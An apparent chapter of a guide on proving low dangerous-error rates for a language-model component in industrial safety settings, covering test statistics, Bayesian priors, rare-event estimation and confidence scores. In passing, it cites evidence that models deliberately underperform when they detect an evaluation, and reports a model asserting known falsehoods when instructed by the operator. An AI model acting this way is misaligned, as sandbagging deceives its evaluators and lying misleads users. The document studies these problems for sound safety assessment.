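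Published safety tests of language models are much smaller than the available computing power would allow. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates what a test with no harmful outputs can establish. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 harmful requests, and one public set has 520. But Kaur finds that for any failure rate below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, even 100,000 independent trials with no harmful outputs cannot halve the odds that a model fails at that rate rather than at half that rate. The message reader's allowance is about 80 times lower than this 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ threshold.

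### When the formula applies to software

IEC 61508 has an annex on using operating experience to estimate the reliability of existing software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, found it sparse and sometimes misleading, and warned against developers who just "put in the numbers". In their example, a client has logs of about 10⁸ failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it at SIL 3, for which 3 × 10⁷ hours would be enough at 95% confidence. They reject this argument because the figure would hold only if future inputs had exactly the same distribution as those in the logs, and the full sequence of inputs between switching on and shutting down almost never repeats.

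The formula assumes a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with two possible outcomes and a constant probability of failure. A Poisson process is the equivalent in continuous time. The table lists Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions for treating software this way and what each would mean for the message reader.

| Condition | Consequence for the message reader |
|---|---|
| The output depends only on the current input | The software clears earlier messages before each new one |
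| Each run starts from a defined state | The prompt, settings and reference documents stay the same |
| The probability of failure is constant | The model version does not change |
| Test inputs and future inputs have an identical distribution | The test messages follow the site's operational profile |
| The test detects every failure and reports no false ones | The answer key contains no errors |
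| No hidden factor affects the results | The test runs on the same kind of server, under the same load, as the live system |

Ladkin and Littlewood also require a deterministic program. A model that samples its answers can still meet the mathematical conditions if it makes a fresh random draw for each message, because a Bernoulli trial may itself involve chance.

Testing is harder when a program remembers earlier inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood allow this if the program resets at known points, but they then count the whole sequence between two resets as one input. If the message reader kept its conversation history for an eight-hour shift, one trial would be a whole shift of 480 messages. The test would have to replay about 37,000 shifts, keeping the messages within each shift in their original order. Clearing the history after each message makes testing much simpler, but it removes context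 that might help the model.

Even developers may not know about hidden factors that affect their software. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer that assured assessors its software did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. For a language model, the test itself could be the hidden factor. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. If a model behaved more cautiously in tests, this would affect every trial, and running more trials would not remove the effect.

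### Repeated answers are not new trials

A team short of messages might run each one many times. Answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two answers to one prompt, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. The effective number of answers cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large n is. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand answers give about as much information as ten independent ones.

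*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, shows the effect in real data. It collected 8,830 responses, but from only 350 prompts, repeated across eight model variants and three test conditions. Responses to the same prompt had a measured correlation of 0.171, so the full set provided only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, and the published error margins were about 2.3 times too narrow.

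This formula describes the precision of an average. Repetition can be even less useful in a test for a rare systematic error. Suppose the message reader always misreads one message in six million and reads all others correctly. A test on 18 million randomly drawn messages has a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the team instead draws 18,000 messages and runs each 1,000 times, the number of queries is the same, but the chance of finding the fault is 0.3%. If this second test finds no errors, the team can claim a limit of only 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per message, a thousand times looser than the allowance. Repetition does help find errors that occur on only some runs of the same message.

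Paraphrases are a milder form of the same problem. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups similar prompts and finds that treating each prompt as independent overstates the effective size of widely used benchmarks. Duplicates that occur naturally in a random sample all count, however, because they will be just as common in live use. If technicians often write "pump OK", for example, a random sample of their notes will contain that phrase many times.

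Random sampling also matters because real messages arrive in episodes. One breakdown can produce dozens of related notes, so a month of consecutive messages contains fewer independent cases than a sample of the same size spread over several years. Records of self-driving cars show how far failures can depart from a Poisson process. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which test cars in California left autonomous mode. For two of the four companies, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as a Poisson process would predict. Once they allowed for this extra variation, one company's apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance.

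### Errors in the answer key

To support a claimed dangerous-error rate of 10⁻⁶, the component must handle three million test messages without a dangerous error. If the answer key is wrong once in a thousand cases, about 3,000 of its answers will be wrong. Some will be "block" where a permit was right, so a perfect component would appear to make dangerous errors. Others will be "permit" where the message gave a reason to block. If the component makes the same mistake, the test counts a dangerous error as a pass. In the worst case, a component with a true dangerous-error rate of nearly one in a thousand could finish the test with no recorded failures.

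People can find the false alarms by rechecking a few thousand recorded failures. The hidden errors are harder to find because they are among nearly three million passes, which nobody has a reason to recheck. Auditing a random sample of the passes would not solve this, because showing that fewer than one in a million is wrong would take about three million checks without finding an error, so the original problem would remain.

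Real answer keys can have far more than one error in a thousand labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. The figure was 99.3% where its two sources of labels agreed and 93.5% where they disagreed. The estimate relies on one listener's judgement of 197 clips, and three of those judgements turned out to be wrong. Deciding whether a repair note reports a fault may be easier, but the labels' error rate would have to be thousands of times lower to support a claim of 10⁻⁶.

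Using other language models as judges makes labels cheaper but doesn't remove shared mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. Asking one judge repeatedly is no better. On one benchmark in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

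Statistics can correct for a judge whose error rates are known. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a labelled set to estimate how often a judge detects real failures and how often it flags correct outputs, then adjusts the pass mark to test whether the true failure rate exceeds a limit. This works at ordinary failure rates, but at a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, a judge that wrongly flags one correct output in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real failure. To separate the two, the team would need to know the false-alarm rate to within about one in a million, which takes roughly a billion labelled cases.

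The team can reduce the number of labels it needs by checking only accepted permits, because a rejected output or a "block" cannot be a dangerous error. It could reduce the number further by testing only on messages that give a reason to block. These make up 5% of the traffic in the running example, so 900,000 of them would replace the 18 million. At one minute each, that cuts the work from 300,000 hours to 15,000. But someone has to find these messages first, and a hurried reader is likely to overlook the same ambiguous notes that the model misreads. A safer source would be a record made independently of the notes, such as later inspections that found a fault.

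### Inputs that match the operational profile

One site produces about 526,000 messages a year, so collecting 18 million would take 34 years, even though parallel copies of the model can read that many in days. The team could instead pool a year of messages from 34 sites, provided the technicians at those sites write about similar machines in similar ways.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test distribution be identical to the future one, not just similar. In their example, some critical software has a maintenance mode that opens when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's operating records leave out this mode because it is not part of normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the recorded ones. A language model could fail in a similar way if a note happened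 to contain words that it treated as an instruction.

The message reader's allowance leaves very little room for such gaps. Six million messages take more than 11 years to arrive, so a kind of message that arrives once in 11 years could use up the whole allowance if the component always misread it. Studying a year of traffic could not rule out such messages.

A test can also contain every kind of input and still give the wrong result because the proportions differ from those in actual use. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their cat and dog results four to three.

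For more complicated settings, Wiesbrock proposes a "probabilistically extended ontology". An ontology here is a structured description of what can occur in the operating environment. In the main example, automatic train operation, it includes tracks, signals, weather and people. Engineers divide each property into classes, such as weak or strong wind, and estimate how often each occurs. They also describe how properties depend on each other, for instance that snow is more likely in cold weather. An algorithm uses these estimates to calculate the probability of every combination of classes, and the team draws test cases in those proportions. The team can also assign existing test cases to the classes and reweight their results, although this changes the statistical confidence.

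The classes should be narrow enough that the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be achieved in practice, but reports experiments in which even rough models gave better results than choosing combinations without regard to frequency. For the message reader, the classes might separate shift reports from emergency notes, and clear sentences from abbreviations.

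At very low error rates, the result depends heavily on the estimated proportion of each message class. Suppose emergency notes make up 1% of messages, and the component makes a dangerous error on one in 100,000 of them and none on other messages. Its overall rate is 10⁻⁷, within the allowance of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. If emergency notes actually make up 3%, the rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the allowance. An average can also hide poor performance on an important class. If the plant required each class to meet the limit separately, every class would need its own 18 million messages.

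Because labelled data are expensive, Wiesbrock recommends combining the method with simulation. A second language model could write millions of maintenance notes from known facts, so the correct answer for each note would already be known. However, the model would only be imitating how technicians write, and its notes could leave out the misspellings, local nicknames and half-finished sentences that cause trouble in practice.

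A more realistic test might use 30,000 real messages, drawn at random from several years of the site's records and carefully labelled. If the component made no dangerous errors, the result would support an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ such errors per message. At 60 messages an hour, that is 0.006 an hour, or 600 times the SIL 1 ceiling.

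## Claiming more than direct testing can show

A stronger claim than the 30,000-message test allows needs further support, such as prior belief about the component, a way of steering the test towards failures, or a proof that covers some of the inputs. Each adds its own assumption, and the result may be an upper bound, a lower bound or an estimate of the failure rate. A safety claim needs an upper bound, a figure that the true failure rate does not exceed. A lower bound can refute a safety claim but not support one, and an estimate may be too high or too low.

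### Prior belief that the component has no faults

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, described two extreme positions on critical software. On the "statistical" view, reliability claims need inference from realistic testing or operation, while on the "perfectionist" view they need convincing signs that the software is free of faults. Conservative Bayesian inference uses both kinds of evidence. The assessor states a probability P that the component is fault-free (has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure), then updates this belief with test results.

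An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need much more than P. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that the assessor would have to state beliefs about infinitely many ranges of failure probability, which is often impractical. The conservative version leaves these beliefs open and takes the worst case. Suppose that all the remaining belief, 1 − P, sits on a single failure probability q. After n trials without a failure, the weight on q shrinks by a factor of (1 − q)ⁿ, while the weight on zero stays the same because a fault-free component passes every trial. The expected probability of failure on the next trial is then:

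E = (1 − P)q(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The table shows the result for a 90% belief in fault-freeness and 10,000 clean trials.

| Value of q | Expected failure probability after the test |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.04 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻² | practically zero |

A very small q does little harm, and a large q would almost certainly have caused a failure during the test. The worst value lies in between, where about one failure would be expected during the test. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) proves that spreading the remaining belief over several values of q cannot give a worse result than concentrating it on the worst one. So 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ is an upper bound on the expected failure probability for anyone who accepts the 90%. A uniform prior gives 1/(n + 2), or about 10⁻⁴, 25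 times higher.

Keeping the 90% and spreading the other 10% evenly between 0 and 1 gives an expected failure probability after the test of only 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,500 times lower than the worst case. The even spread puts nearly all its weight on high failure probabilities, which 10,000 clean trials rule out. This prior appears cautious because it implies, before the test, that a faulty component would fail half the time on average, but Strigini and Povyakalo describe that appearance as deceptive.

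For the message reader, the worst case depends on P as follows.

| Belief that the component is fault-free | Expected dangerous errors per message after 30,000 clean messages | Clean messages needed to meet the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 240,000 |
| 99% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 22,000 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the 18 million messages of the plain test, because that test gives a 95% confidence limit instead of an expected value. With a uniform prior, it would take about six million messages to bring the expected value down to the allowance. But if the assessor were about 98.7% sure beforehand that the component was fault-free, a realistic test of 30,000 messages would be enough.

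The same prior also improves predictions over long periods. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a fleet of cars that has run for a year without failure. Under a uniform prior, the chance of another year without failure is 50%. A 50% prior belief that the cars are free of faults raises that chance to more than 80% in the worst case, and a 90% belief raises it to more than 95%.

A single dangerous error during the test invalidates the argument. The component then certainly has a fault, so all the belief moves to q, about which the assessor has stated nothing. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage because it matches normal practice. When a product reputed to be free of design faults fails, engineers usually withdraw it and look for the cause.

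### Justifying the belief for a language model

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for P. A developer may have a record of similar products that proved fault-free, or its checks may be known to catch a high percentage of faults. They admit that both depend on knowing that earlier products had no faults left, which nobody can know for certain. A year later, in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to test whether confidence gained from following a standard leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation, a link that needed testing even for conventional software.

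The belief looks much weaker for machine learning. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider a perfect, or even possibly perfect, model unlikely for any real application because failures are "too easy to find". The model in the running example makes two dangerous errors in every thousand messages, so it is not fault-free. The combination of model and gate could be fault-free, but only if every one of those errors scored below the threshold.

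A test of 30,000 messages would provide little evidence that the gate is reliable enough. The model would make about 60 dangerous errors, and if the gate stopped all 60, the test would show at 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than one in 20, when it needs to miss fewer than one in 12,000. The developer's record also adds little evidence, because a new model version or a new prompt is a new product, and earlier language models are known to have made errors. This kind of belief is easier to defend for a simple, separate check on the model's output.

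### Prior belief in a small failure rate

An assessor who cannot believe in zero might still believe in a very low failure probability, q₀. Strigini and Povyakalo call this "quasi-fault-freeness" and give the same worst-case reasoning for it. The weight P now sits on q₀:

E = [Pq₀(1 − q₀)ⁿ + (1 − P)q(1 − q)ⁿ] ÷ [P(1 − q₀)ⁿ + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

When the probabilities are small, the worst case is almost exactly q₀ plus the figure for a fault-free component. With a 90% belief in q₀ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 clean trials, the worst case is 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. The difference matters more in long tests, because no number of clean trials can bring the worst case below q₀. A belief in one dangerous error per million messages could therefore never support the message reader's allowance of one in six million.

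With q₀ = 10⁻⁷, a 90% belief and about 590,000 clean messages would be enough. But 10⁻⁷ errors per message is 6 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is within SIL 1, so the assessor would have to be 90% sure that the component met its target before seeing any results. Littlewood and Strigini found the same dependence on the prior when they worked backwards from their 1,000-hour test.

A nonzero rate also holds only for one operational profile, whereas a component with no faults remains fault-free at any site with the same range of inputs and the same correct responses. Belief in a nonzero rate can survive one failure, unlike belief in fault-freeness, but the worst case still rises sharply. If the test of 10,000 trials with q₀ = 10⁻⁶ contained one failure, the worst case would rise from 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴.

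The assessor can state more than P without stating a complete prior, adding as much detail as the evidence justifies. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the worst-case result approaches the ordinary Bayesian result as the prior becomes fully specified.

### HIP-LLM: reliability under an operational profile

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition of software reliability to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, defines reliability R(n, π) as the probability that a model completes the next n tasks without failure when the tasks are drawn independently from the operational profile π. If the success probability per task were exactly p, R would be pⁿ, so a model that succeeds 87% of the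 time would complete ten tasks in a row only about one time in four. A message reader exactly at its SIL 1 allowance would have about a 92% chance of going a year without a dangerous error.

The method divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Within a domain, the subdomains' success probabilities come from a shared bell-like distribution with mean μ and strength ν. A high ν means the subdomains are probably similar, so results from one subdomain affect the estimate for another. Domains are independent. The method then averages the subdomains into domains, and the domains into one figure for the whole model, using weights from the operational profile.

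The priors for μ and ν are "imprecise" because the assessor gives a range for each of their parameters instead of a single value. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in ten, and the prior is a Beta(α, β) distribution, which acts like α earlier heads and β earlier tails. If α and β are both 2, the expected chance of heads is 5/14, or 0.36. If each can be anywhere from 1 to 3, the expected chance ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. HIP-LLM similarly produces a band of distributions for each success probability, and the width of the band shows how much the result depends on the prior.

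Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried it on four older models and four benchmarks, starting a new session for each task. The models answered the following shares of questions correctly.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (basic Python) | 44.0% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 44.7% |
| DS-1000 (data science in Python) | 49.0% | 42.0% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
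| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 89.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| RACE-H (multiple choice on a text) | 82.0% | 55.2% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

The operational profile weights each benchmark by its size because there was no real usage data, which gives reasoning 85% of the total. The choice of profile matters most for GPT-4o. Its weighted average score is 87% if RACE-H makes up 10% of the reasoning tasks, but 59% if RACE-H makes up 90%. The same change lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's average only from 89% to 85%.

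Some of the published results are inconsistent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report an expected success probability of 0.80 to 0.87 on the next task for all four models, but GPT-4o's scores, weighted by their profile, average only 0.68. In their simulations, the true reliability was 0.586. With 1,900 test results and the correct profile, HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged from 0.574 to 0.582, and its 90% interval of 0.545 to 0.610 contained the true value. But with 19,000 results, two of the three central ranges lay entirely below their own 90% intervals, which is impossible for medians.

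HIP-LLM can provide an upper bound on the failure probability, but the bound holds only for the chosen range of priors and the assumed profile, and only if the scoring is free of errors. The method is useful because it makes these choices visible, but it does not reduce the amount of evidence needed to support a low failure rate. In the simplest version of the model, with one domain and a single Beta prior, 30,000 messages read without a failure would meet the message reader's allowance only if the prior were equivalent to nearly six million earlier successes.

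### Testing where failures are more likely

Instead of adding belief, a team can try to see more failures in a test of the same length. In importance sampling, it includes more of the inputs it expects to cause trouble and then corrects for this by weighting each failure:

estimated failure probability = average of F(x) × D(x) ÷ S(x)

Here D(x) is the frequency of input x in use, S(x) is its frequency in the test, and F(x) is 1 if the component fails on x and 0 if it does not. Suppose again that emergency notes make up 1% of messages and that the component makes a dangerous error on one in 100,000 of them and on no other messages. A plain test of a million messages would include 10,000 emergency notes and would probably find no errors. If half of the test messages were emergency notes, the team would expect five errors. Each would count as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate would be 5 ×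 0.02 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁷, which is the true failure rate.

The result is an estimate, and most of the saving disappears when the team wants an upper bound. Even if the component correctly handles all 500,000 ordinary messages in the same test, this shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate on ordinary messages is below 6 × 10⁻⁶, about 36 times the allowance. Concentrating on emergency notes helps to measure failures there but cannot show that there are none elsewhere. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the test distribution gives too little weight to some of the failures, the correction factors can become so large that the estimate is useless, even though the test contains many failures.

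Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well such estimates work at very low probabilities. They used models with one, two or four layers and random inputs with independently drawn tokens, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's highest-scoring output. They chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and ran each model about 4.3 billion times to obtain the true values. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually produce no instances of the event.

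Their importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely. To do this, they use gradients, which show how changing an input token would affect the target token's logit. One method treats each position in the input separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together. If either method finds no failing inputs, its estimate is likely to be zero.

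Wu and Hilton therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which does not need a failing input. The main version records the model's internal activations on n inputs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, making n² artificial records, and counts how many would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, there are more than four billion combinations. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent. Activation extrapolation and importance sampling both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports that the independence assumption tends to make estimates for rare events too high. For a safety claim, an overestimate is better than an underestimate, but the method does not guarantee that the true rate is below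 the estimate.

The team could apply these methods to the message reader if it looked only at messages that give a reason to block. "Permit" would then always be the dangerous output, like the single target token in Wu and Hilton's work. The team would still need a formula for the probability of every possible message, and technicians do not choose each word independently of the others. Wu and Hilton also adjusted their raw estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real component.

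### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each test query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than recording only whether the model failed. Most values are tiny, but the highest ones show how close the model came to failing. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), because extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

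Suppose the message reader is tested on messages it should block. In the worst 1% of them, the probability of "permit" is at least 10⁻⁴, and in the worst 0.1% it is at least 0.01. The corresponding scores are −2.22 and −1.53, so the score rises by 0.69 for each factor of ten. With greedy decoding and only two possible answers, the model issues a permit when the probability exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0.37. If this trend continues, about two in a million of these messages will reach that score. Since only 5% of all messages should be blocked, the forecast is 9 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous errors per message, which is within the allowance.

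If the second measurement had been 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast would have been 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, nearly three times the allowance. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to the particular test set. They generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions on each of several dangerous substances, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

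A forecast that is too low a third of the time cannot serve as an upper bound, but a team could still use it after a small test as a warning that a component is likely to exceed its allowance. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and it cannot detect kinds of messages that don't follow the trend. For example, if a rare abbreviation reverses the meaning of a note, the elicitation probabilities of ordinary notes might show no sign of the problem.

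### Bounds and estimates for a single prompt

Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and study the random variation in the model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, and finds that for most prompts, 1,000 such samples give about the same estimate as 10,000 plain ones. This comparison cannot confirm estimates far below 10⁻⁴, because 10,000 plain samples would usually contain no harmful answers at rates that low.

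Importance sampling of this kind usually needs a second distribution that produces harmful answers more often. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead estimate the probability of rare events by sampling only from the original model. At intervals, they use the model's internal signals to identify half-finished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event, and give those answers more of the remaining samples.

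Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a true lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt. They treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, with a probability given by the model. Their search expands the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When an answer becomes harmful, they add its probability to a running total and stop following it, on the assumption that no later words can make it harmless. The total includes only harmful answers that the search has found, so it can never exceed the true probability, though a poor search makes the bound less useful.

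One experiment tested a small Llama model with a request for the ingredients of an explosive. At a temperature of 1, plain sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 0.052 on the probability of one. The tree search, with the same budget of 1,000 tokens, gave a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability could be anywhere between these figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The upper bound is loose mainly because the budget was small, equivalent to about 69 complete answers, none of them harmful. More samples would lower it, but as slowly as in any plain test.

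Tree search improves only the lower bound on the failure rate, since unexplored branches might also be harmful, but that bound can be enough for an assessor to reject a claim. If one standard message made up 1% of the traffic and the search showed that the model wrongly permitted it with a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, the overall rate would be at least 10⁻⁶. This is six times the message reader's allowance, so the claim would fail without further testing.

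To support the claim, the team needs an upper bound over all messages, weighted by how often they occur. Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension from one prompt to a distribution of prompts to future work. If the message reader answers each message with one token, either "permit" or "block", the software can read the exact probability of each answer from the model in a single run, so the main difficulty is the number of different messages.

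### Proving some inputs safe and testing the rest

Ray and Thakkar obtain upper bounds over all inputs. Their method divides a program's inputs into regions and uses a solver, a tool for automatic proofs, to show that the program behaves correctly throughout some of them. It then samples only from the remaining regions. This produces an interval that contains the true rate at the chosen confidence. The interval's width depends on the uncertainty in the sampled regions and the total probability of regions that are neither proved nor sampled. The interval stays valid whenever the team stops testing, so extending a test after looking at the results does not weaken the claim, although it would with the plain formula.

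Testing alone takes about three billion failure-free runs to show, with 95% confidence, that a program fails on fewer than one input in 10⁹. If a proof covers all inputs except a region with probability w, the number of runs falls to 3w ÷ 10⁻⁹, which is three million for w = 10⁻³ and 3,000 for w = 10⁻⁶.

This works for programs that a solver can analyse. Ray and Thakkar could fully evaluate 126 of 601 benchmark programs. Many of the others used unsupported features or had loops that ran past the time limit. The method calculated the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that traditional proof methods, which already struggle with programs of several thousand lines, can handle neural networks with millions or billions of neurons. They also note that methods for proving that small changes to an input do not affect a network's answer work only for limited network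 sizes or limited changes.

The ordinary code around a language model is much easier to analyse than the model itself. Suppose 90% of messages are standard phrases such as "pump OK", which conventional code handles without calling the model. If engineers prove that code correct, only the remaining 10% can cause a dangerous error. The clean test then shrinks from 18 million messages to 1.8 million, with a tenth of the labelling and computing. But one site sends the model only about 53,000 messages a year, so collecting enough from that site would still take 34 years.

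The bound also depends on knowing the operational profile exactly, as Ray and Thakkar state. If the share of free-text messages rose from 10% to 20%, testing 1.8 million of them without a failure would support a limit only half as strict.

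## Choosing a confidence score and testing it at strict error limits

The gate in the running example has to stop 99.992% of the model's dangerous errors to reduce their rate from 0.12 an hour to the SIL 1 ceiling of 10⁻⁵ an hour. It can separate wrong outputs from correct ones only as well as its confidence score does.

The choice of score depends partly on how much of the model an engineer can access. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, written for shipping, energy and other industries, groups scores by the access they need. "Black-box" scores use only the model's inputs and outputs, "grey-box" scores also use token probabilities, and "white-box" scores need the model's internals. A plant that uses a commercial model over the internet often receives only the output text, which rules out several of the methods below.

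### Token probabilities

The software that runs a model computes a probability for every token the model writes, so the cheapest scores combine those numbers. For an answer of L tokens, the sequence probability is their product:

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Programs usually add the logarithms of these factors instead of multiplying the factors, and the negative of that sum is the negative log-likelihood. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, also test the average of the logarithms over all tokens and the probability of the least likely token. The next table shows all three scores for invented answers, with the average converted back into a probability.

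| Answer | Product | Average per token | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, one at 0.60 and the rest at 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 20 tokens, one at 0.60 and the rest at 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 tokens, all at 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The product penalises length, so the long answer with no doubtful token scores lowest. The average barely changes when a 20-token answer contains one doubtful token, even if that token is the word "not".

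All three scores measure how likely the model was to write its output, which is different from how likely that output is to be true. If the message reader answers with a single token, the scores are identical. If it writes out its reasons first, the probability of the final "permit" depends on those reasons and can be close to 1 even when they contain a mistake.

### Stated confidence

A model can also output its confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompted 15 models for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100 in the same reply. This method works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of the reply, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

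Some models are also easily influenced by their instructions. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 is more willing than its other recent models to assert claims it knows to be false when the operator tells it to in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). A team that relies on a model's stated confidence should therefore test that confidence with the exact prompt the plant will use.

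### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to run the same message several times with random sampling and see how often the answers agree. If eight answers in ten are the same, the score is 0.8. This works well for fixed answers such as "permit" and "block", but free text can express one meaning in many ways. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are.

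Suppose a technician writes "guard back on, interlock still bridged, part due Thurs", and the language model component has to report whether the interlock works. The interlock is a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Ten answers sampled from the component might fall into three groups.

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not working | "interlock bypassed", "still bridged", "interlock disabled", "out of service until Thursday", "not working yet", "bypassed, awaiting part" | 0.6 |
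| Working | "interlock restored", "back in service", "guard and interlock OK" | 0.3 |
| Not stated | "the note doesn't say" | 0.1 |

The entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups:

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Because the ten texts above all differ in wording, counting exact texts would give 2.30 and greatly overstate the model's uncertainty. Entropy also uses more information than simple agreement, which measures only the size of the largest group. If six answers match, agreement is the same whether the other four share one meaning or all differ, but entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

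The grouping usually needs a second language model to decide whether two answers imply each other. If that model mistakenly grouped "back in service" with "out of service until Thursday", the entropy would fall and the gate might accept a wrong answer.

Ten samples also give a coarse score, whose lowest value above 0 is 0.33, when one answer in ten differs. A model that writes the same wrong answer 99% of the time will produce ten identical wrong answers, and so score 0, in 90% of cases. No threshold can separate these from correct answers that also score 0. For a component that writes only "permit" or "block", sampling only estimates a probability that grey-box software can read directly in one run.

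DNV warns that consistent answers are not necessarily factually reliable. A model that has learned the wrong meaning for a site's abbreviation may misread it the same way ten times out of ten.

### Probes on internal activations

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers and predicts whether the answer will be correct. It usually computes

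probability of being correct = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the formula fits answers already marked right or wrong. A probe needs white-box access but adds almost no running cost, and it can produce a score before the model writes its first word.

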